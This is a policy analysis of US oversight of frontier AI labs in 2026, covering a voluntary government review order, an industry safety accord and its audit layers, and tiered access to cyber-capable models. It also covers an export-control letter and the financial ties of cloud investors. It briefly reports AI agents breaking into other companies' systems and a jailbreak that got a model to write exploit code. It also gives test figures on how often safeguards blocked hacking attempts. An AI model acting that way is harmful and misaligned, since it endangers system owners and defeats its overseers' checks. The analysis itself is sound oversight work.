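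The review scheme authorizes no mandatory license, preclearance or permit, and the order does not specify what happens if the government's testers find something alarming. A lab could therefore hear their concerns and still release the model on schedule. Under the White House text, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company that the selectors rejected as a partner could not use the order as grounds to sue, nor could a lab that thought the NSA had misjudged its model.

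The administration had considered making review mandatory in an early, unsigned draft, according to Tom's Hardware, and some industry officials pushed for a review window as short as 14 days, according to Engadget. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying a release. He also said the White House meant the order to apply only to models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, not to each new version, as CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports. The order leaves the threshold to the NSA, so Sacks's reading may not prevail, and outsiders will have trouble finding out whether it does because the benchmark is secret. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Engadget that an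 opaque procedure would let an administration block a model for political reasons and claim it did so for security. He had not yet seen the final order, which gives the government no power to block a model but keeps the secrecy he objected to.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). An article in Just Security approves of the benchmark but objects that a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". This is the order's main weakness, because the labs most likely to submit a model are those already inclined to be careful, and even they can stop if a rival gains by staying out. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, emphasizes how much machinery the order creates for a scheme that is "voluntary in form". Congress could later make the review compulsory without having to invent the test. While the order lasts, it also improves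 on the 2023 commitments, because a government agency with its own expertise examines the model when a lab does take part.

### The White House accord, layer by layer

The accord of 29 September 2026 leaves far more to the companies, and one of them, Meta, largely wrote it. In the regulatory model, Meta is a target of regulation, but it drafted the rule that the regulator signed. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea after talking with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed on it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). Administration officials reportedly helped shape the text too.

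The signatories were Trump, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and executives from the chip company AMD and the data company Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord does not cover Microsoft's and Amazon's own models, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments. Microsoft had, however, agreed in May to let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of its models.

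The one-page text describes "four layers of controls and audits". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes all four.

The first layer is internal controls. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That last phrase reflects disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in the previous months that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. This layer is broader than the June order, which covers only cyber capabilities and applies only once a lab offers a model for review. But the text does not define "robust" controls or set a level of danger at which a company must stop training or hold back a model.

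In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Such a team can see more than any outsider, including failed training runs and models the company never releases. But its members are employees, and their findings could delay a product their employer wants to sell.

The third layer is an external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". This measures the controls against the company's own intention, so an auditor could truthfully report that a lab's monitoring works as designed even if the design is poor. Business Standard notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* reports that each company chooses its own evaluator and can decide whether to publish the findings. The company presumably also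 pays the evaluator.

Finally, an independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The auditors can therefore report to someone above the managers whose work they review, as financial auditors do in large companies. But if the committee does not act on a serious warning, the accord does not require anyone to tell the government.

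Three of the four layers are therefore inside the company, and the company can keep the fourth layer's findings private. The signatories say the layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the public may never see any results to base that confidence on.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Shared standards might help with the weakness in the third layer by giving auditors something to measure against other than each lab's intentions. Setting them together also carries a legal risk, because competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out.

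### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House then published five deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company is to do | By |
| --- | --- |
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
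| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and review how well it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The order of these dates is awkward. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and the first board review may take place on the day the standards are due, when there would be little compliance to review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also "internal", so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum.

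Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Counting from the task force's announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the start of February 2027, just after the companies' last deadline. It would be a natural place to tell the public which labs met their deadlines.

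The White House's list of companies differs slightly from the list of signatories. Musk signed for xAI, while the December statement names SpaceX, another company he runs.

### What the wording commits the companies to

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticizes its wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. In the accord's central sentence, the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can show that a company failed to believe something, and would want "will" or "shall" instead. The signatories use "will" for a promise of their own only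 near the end, where they agree to meet regularly about standards. On this reading, a company that held the meetings but ignored all four layers would not have broken the accord.

This reading is a little too harsh. The text, as quoted by Republic World, also includes the sentence "each of our companies are committed to doing this", where "this" refers to the controls and audits. An ordinary reader would take that as a promise about what the companies themselves will do, but it is a vague one, with no date and no description of what would count as having done it.

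The December statement is firmer. According to the White House, the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by a set date and "committed to having in place" their minimum standards. However, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet, so a company that tries and fails to do this has still kept its commitment.

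The former official also judges the accord by the legal standard for CFIUS agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord does poorly on effectiveness because nothing in it changes the companies' commercial incentive to keep making their models more capable. Audits may still have some effect if they reveal faults that a lab would rather fix than leave.

Some of the companies' promises are easier to verify than others. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. Outsiders will find it much harder to establish whether the controls work, because only the auditor and the company will know. Anyone who repeats Wang and colleagues' scoring exercise in two years may again be grading companies on what they chose to disclose.

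Monitoring and enforcement are weaker still. The task force met the companies and obtained dates from them, which is more follow-up than the 2023 commitments provided for, but it has no stated power to inspect a lab, and the accord contains no penalties. Any voluntary pledge would fail a test of enforceability, so the comparison with CFIUS is somewhat unfair and is useful mainly for showing where the committee's power comes from. Companies go to CFIUS for permission to do a deal, and the committee can withhold it until the terms are satisfactory. The labs needed no permission from the White House, and the June order had ruled out using its review scheme to create such a requirement.

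### A broken promise as consumer deception

Defenders of voluntary pledges can reply that existing law already punishes some broken promises. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning it matters to the consumer's decision. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* sets out this test and describes how the agency proposes to apply it to AI systems that give deliberately distorted answers. The proposal does not concern safety pledges, so applying the test to the accord would extend it to a new kind of case.

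Suppose a lab tells its customers in January 2027 that an independent auditor has examined its safety controls, and no auditor has. The FTC would have a good case, because this is a false statement of fact and a hospital choosing between two AI products might well rely on it. Now suppose an auditor did examine the controls and found that they were failing, and the lab advertises the audit without mentioning the result. The statement is true, but the FTC could still bring a case by showing that the omission was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered to the purchase. Finally, suppose the lab had pledged to hire an auditor but announces that it no longer will. Customers who buy after the announcement have not been misled, but the FTC could perhaps act on behalf of earlier customers if the pledge was likely to mislead them and mattered to their decision to buy.

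Deception law therefore gives a lab much more reason to be truthful about its safety work than to do it. It can also encourage vagueness, because a lab that promises a specific test by a specific date creates far more evidence against itself than one that says it takes safety seriously. Such vagueness is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues recommend.

The FTC still brings such cases. In August 2026 it finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service (FTC, 2026). That sum would matter little to a frontier lab, although violating an FTC order can bring further penalties. The case also concerned what a product did, which is easier to prove than the state of a lab's internal controls.

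It is also uncertain whether the FTC would be willing to act. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review its investigations and past orders so that they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly on that ground (Krawiec, 2026, *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence*). According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency still pursues false claims about AI products but brings fewer cases about what the products can do. A lie about an audit would be the kind of false claim it still pursues. But Ferguson, as chairman of the FTC, would be deciding whether to sue companies whose cooperation he needs as vice chair of the task force.

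Other enforcers have no such conflict. Crowell & Moring lists state attorneys general, the Securities and Exchange Commission and private plaintiffs among those now investigating alleged harms from AI. One of them might take action against a lab that misdescribed its audits even if the FTC did nothing.

### Whether the accord may become law

The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They don't agree on how much more is necessary. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. Sacks treated it more as an achievement in itself, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

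The 2023 commitments are a discouraging precedent, because they too were supposed to last until regulation replaced them. Biden's Executive Order 14110 made part of the same agenda legally binding, but Trump revoked it fifteen months later. Three years after the first companies signed, new voluntary promises had followed the old ones at the federal level.

States have moved faster. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. In Congress, a pending bill called the FRONTIER Act includes many of the accord's elements. If the companies have auditors and board committees in place by early 2027, legislators will find it easier to require them, and the companies will have a weaker case that the requirement is impractical. Legislators would first need to make the accord's wording more precise. A statute that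 copied it would require labs to have "robust" controls that operate "as intended", and a court would have to decide what those terms meant.

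## Letting labs decide who may use restricted models

A lab that considers a model too dangerous to give to everyone has to decide who may use it. Since spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved their most capable hacking tools for defenders they approve. These tools can find flaws in almost any software, so the labs' choice of users also affects whose systems get repaired first. A health ministry with too little vaccine faces a similar problem, but unlike the labs, it has to defend its priorities in public.

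### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, after training a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to have time to fix their software first.

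Eleven organizations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are large cloud providers that also sell access to Anthropic's models, so they both distributed Mythos and used it on their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use.

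On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organizations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

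This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, because everyone who runs a widely used program benefits when its maker fixes it. But it favors large vendors over organizations that matter a great deal to fewer people. An attack on the tax office of a country of five million could badly hurt that country, but it could never affect 100 million people.

Anthropic did not list the new partners, explain how it had estimated the number of people affected, or specify the security requirements. According to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*, the Financial Times learned from its sources that the new partners included Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. There is a case for keeping the names secret, because attackers could use a membership list to learn who holds a powerful hacking tool and whose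 code may contain unfixed flaws, but that argument hardly applies to the criteria for membership.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations seeking access had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic. Lobbying favors those who already know someone at the company. Axios also notes that selective access lets the labs earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals, so the company that decides who is trustworthy is also choosing its customers.

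### Trusted access at OpenAI, and Anthropic's new tiers

OpenAI mainly restricts what a model will agree to do. In May 2026 it offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in a piece of web software. The ordinary model refuses to write a program that exploits the flaw. The same model will write the program for a verified defender in the Trusted Access for Cyber program, but will not run it against a live website. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will run it against a live website. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

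Under Glasswing, by contrast, outsiders had no access to Mythos. Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach on 9 June, when it released one model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which passed requests about hacking and some about biology to an older model. Selected Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second access program and created three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

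| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Simulated attacks, with the system owner's permission | Organizations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | None |

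How much the safeguards block depends heavily on the access tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried ten multistage hacking challenges five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded.

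Anthropic now publishes much of what it looks for in applicants. A security-testing firm, for example, can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a recognized accreditation or has been publicly credited with finding a flaw. A small firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for the models they already used, so the unpublished choices of April and June still affect who holds the least restricted access.

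OpenAI's program, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red, and only organizations can apply for Red. OpenAI weighs identity checks, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is reasonable if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but it is vague enough to justify almost any decision.

### The EU agency's three-month wait

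ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that helps member states defend their networks, was not among the launch partners, and the European Commission had to ask Anthropic, a private American company, for access. The Next Web reported that the two sides held four or five meetings and made little progress. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to a new model of its own. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic had recently declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

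Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates the meeting to 29 May. Over the following weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

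ENISA could not yet use the model, though. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the parties were still negotiating terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. This issue is difficult for any such program. To catch misuse, a lab needs to monitor how customers use a dangerous model, but a public agency searching for its own weaknesses has good reason not to show them to a foreign company.

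On 12 June, Washington barred foreigners from the model. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). In September, about three months after the offer, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An insider said that Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, had not received Mythos 5.1 either.

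### The order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. The order applied "until further notice" and covered foreigners inside the United States, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

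Anthropic shut off both models for every customer because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and so could not exclude only foreigners. The shutdown also affected people who used the models through cloud providers. When access returned, Anthropic restored the models on its own services first and promised to re-enable them on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as quickly as possible. In the meantime, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to check whether any provider was still sending their requests to the suspended models.

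Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without the public comment period that normally precedes a rule. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on an export regulation and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. PYMNTS describes the concern as civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. Lawfare explains that the order covered foreigners in the United States because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home countries.

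The department had often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that applying one to the mere use of an AI model was unprecedented. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never obtains the model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter nevertheless controlled the models and did not mention individual answers. Lawfare still considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

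Commerce acted without a formal interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

Officials were concerned by a report that Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had got around its safeguards. The researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, a launch partner in Glasswing and a seller of Anthropic's models, was therefore also the source of the evidence against one of them.

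Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that withdrawing a model whenever somebody finds a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases. In later tests, it found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried reproduced the exploit. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a release, but wanted a statute with a transparent and fair procedure.

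The technical evidence favors Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published an answer. Officials had some reason to be cautious, because Anthropic itself had called Mythos too dangerous for general use and the researchers had partly bypassed the safeguards that separated Fable from Mythos. A short pause to investigate would have been defensible, but an unpublished letter with 90 minutes' notice and no end date was much harder to justify.

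### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), which were American organizations. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad.

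Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. The company said it would give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a technique by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to use and to find. Such a scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about the seriousness of a bypass that both had seen.

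Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly regarding foreign users. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote about "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop.

The episode also affected OpenAI, which in late June, at officials' request, limited GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved. Within weeks of President Trump's order on voluntary review, the government had imposed a license requirement on one lab under a different law and obtained a restricted release from another simply by asking.

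### Did defenders get a head start?

The main argument for gated access is that defenders can repair software before attackers obtain similar models. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of these flaws are critical or high severity. Only some partners supplied data, so Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

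People outside the program also benefit. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, anyone who installs the update is safer. Since August, Anthropic has also worked with security companies to run Mythos inside their products. Customers get a suggested repair or a warning but cannot prompt the model directly (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). This is probably the best available answer to the complaint that restricted release protects only a few organizations.

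After finding a flaw, however, somebody still has to confirm it, write a repair and get users to install it, and these steps have become the bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The figures also do not show how many of the flaws a public model would have found. Claude Security, a product that then used the publicly available Opus 4.8, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. The evidence suggests that some defenders have a head start, but nobody has shown how large it is.

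It is also temporary, because restricting one lab's model does not restrict other companies' models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access. Hurel objects that labs and governments decide on it case by case, increasingly in the name of national security, with little public debate. Writing while the June restrictions were in force, Hurel identifies three consequences.

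Each lab sets its own access tiers and conditions, so a security firm that satisfies Anthropic must start again with OpenAI. Researchers have told people in Hurel's field that they often do not understand what kind of access they have received. Common definitions would help. But if the whole industry used a single approval process, a firm that was wrongly refused could no longer try another lab.

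Hurel argues that exclusion affects every country except the United States. That overstated Glasswing's restrictions in early June, when it had partners in more than 15 countries. But the order of 12 June supported the claim by showing that Washington could cut off allies overnight. Hurel expects such episodes to push governments towards home-grown and open-weight models. Hurel also contrasts the secret American threshold for reviewing models with the EU AI Office's published statutory powers to demand access.

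Hurel uses "capture" to mean that governments can steer a lab's commercial decisions for their own purposes, whereas the usual worry is that companies will influence their regulator. A lab negotiating alone is easier to pressure, especially one that the Pentagon has already labeled a supply chain risk. It may also cooperate willingly, since a close relationship with the government can bring contracts. Capture is the best supported of the three concerns. Anthropic expanded its cooperation with the government while trying to get its models back, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 without any public legal order. Some of that cooperation may be good policy, but outsiders cannot tell which parts the labs would have chosen freely.

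### Terms for a fair access scheme

Anthropic's evidence list for Red Team Access shows that a lab can publish detailed criteria without revealing who has access. The top tier needs equally detailed published criteria, including what the US government checks and whether it can veto an applicant. If a lab ranks applicants by the number of people an attack would affect, it should also decide whether to reserve places for small countries and essential local services.

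OpenAI tells rejected applicants that its support staff cannot explain the checks behind a decision. Some secrecy is justified, because detailed explanations could help an impostor prepare a better application. A lab could still give the general reason, such as unproven identity, weak account security or an unsuitable use, so that an honest applicant would know what to correct.

A proper appeal would go to someone who had not made the first decision. For refusals that involve the government, that person would need authority to question the government's advice as well as the lab's. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps those with new evidence but not those whose evidence the company misjudged. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision. When OpenAI discovered a fault in its verification process, it removed the affected users' access, apologized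 and asked them to reapply with no guarantee of success. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing, and such a body could also hear appeals.

Applicants need a deadline for a decision, and Specialized Access does not set one. The restriction itself should also expire unless the lab can justify renewing it, because the case for a head start weakens once comparable models are public. Government orders should expire in the same way. If Lutnick's letter had lapsed after 14 days unless he gave written reasons for renewing it, officials would still have had time to investigate Amazon's report, and Anthropic's customers would have known when to expect an answer.

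## Checking whether an intermediary is independent

An intermediary is independent if it can report a lab's failings, or act on them, without suffering for it. Few of the companies involved would fully pass that test, so it is more useful to find out where each one is compromised and how badly. A regulator can check who owns the intermediary and what it owns, who pays it, who supplies its information, and whether anyone could replace it. Company filings show most of the ownership and payments, but tracing the information and looking for a substitute take more judgment.

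### Who owns what

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by FTC staff, describes how the cloud companies received significant shareholdings in the labs and some rights to their revenue. The labs had to spend much of the money invested in them on the investor's cloud, which the staff call circular spending. Some agreements also gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment, or possible influence through consultation rights and board seats. The staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal.

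Public reports at the time put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. Amazon has since invested about $18 billion in total and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which draws on Anthropic's filing before its public share sale in November 2026. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) gives Microsoft's latest figures. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. OpenAI, long tied to Microsoft, agreed in February 2026 to buy more computing from Amazon, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026).

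| Company | Shares in labs | What labs have agreed to buy from it | Its cut of labs' sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | About 9% of Anthropic, plus notes convertible into another 11% | Anthropic: at least $110 billion through 2036. OpenAI: a further $100 billion over eight years | A fee on Claude sales through its cloud |
| Google | At least 6.6% of Anthropic | Anthropic: at least $114.5 billion through 2033 | A fee on Claude sales through its cloud |
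| Microsoft | About 24% of OpenAI, and a holding in Anthropic | OpenAI: a further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025. Anthropic: at least $44.9 billion | Reportedly 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and a fee on Claude sales |
| Nvidia | A holding in Anthropic, after a pledge of up to $10 billion | Anthropic: one gigawatt of capacity on Nvidia systems | – |

Anthropic owes the three cloud companies these minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity. It also depends on them to reach customers, since sales through their clouds brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar they collected for Claude, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that its reliance on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts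 of interest".

Amazon and Google do not control Anthropic. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, but each company can waive its own cap, so a regulator should not rely on either cap.

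A checker can have a conflict of interest even without votes. Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the price Anthropic set for its new shares. Amazon booked pre-tax gains of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Globes' *דוחות אמזון מאכזבים; המניה נופלת במסחר המאוחר* reports that it booked about $53.4 billion in the second quarter, mainly from Anthropic. That is three times the operating income of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in the following quarter. Google's private investments, mainly a stake that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, gained $77.4 billion in the second quarter but only about $3 billion in the third, according to El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*. A finding that Anthropic had broken a safety rule could turn such gains into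 losses.

Whether an intermediary has a conflict of interest depends on what it is checking. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes a $26 billion private sale in November 2026 in which Nvidia again bought Anthropic shares. That month's chip-access rule requires suppliers to look into who uses the data centers they sell to. Nvidia has a reason to overlook a Chinese customer because it wants to sell chips. Its stake in Anthropic gives it no obvious further reason, since that customer may well compete with Anthropic.

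### What Microsoft would lose by cutting off OpenAI

Suppose Microsoft's records suggested that OpenAI had broken a rule, and that the proper response was to cut off its computing power for two weeks. Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, nearly 11 percent of its total revenue of $92.3 billion. If all of that stopped, the two weeks would cost:

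$10 billion ÷ 92 days × 14 days ≈ $1.5 billion

The loss of revenue would probably be smaller. The $10 billion includes both payments for cloud services and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales, and OpenAI could maintain some of those sales by using other clouds. Microsoft does not disclose the split. It could also use the idle chips for other work. In January 2026 its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that its cloud business could grow faster if it had more capacity, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*.

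But Microsoft has much more at stake than two weeks' revenue.

| What Microsoft has at stake | Amount | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money OpenAI already owes it | $7.2 billion | September 2026 |
| Future orders from OpenAI (45% of a $625 billion backlog) | About $281 billion | January 2026 |
| Its shares in OpenAI | About $135 billion | November 2025 |

These amounts overlap, so they should not be added together, and a short cut-off would not eliminate any of them. But if the news reduced the value of Microsoft's $135 billion shareholding by 10 percent, Microsoft would lose $13.5 billion, nine times the lost revenue. OpenAI might also try to get out of its contracts or place its next order with Amazon.

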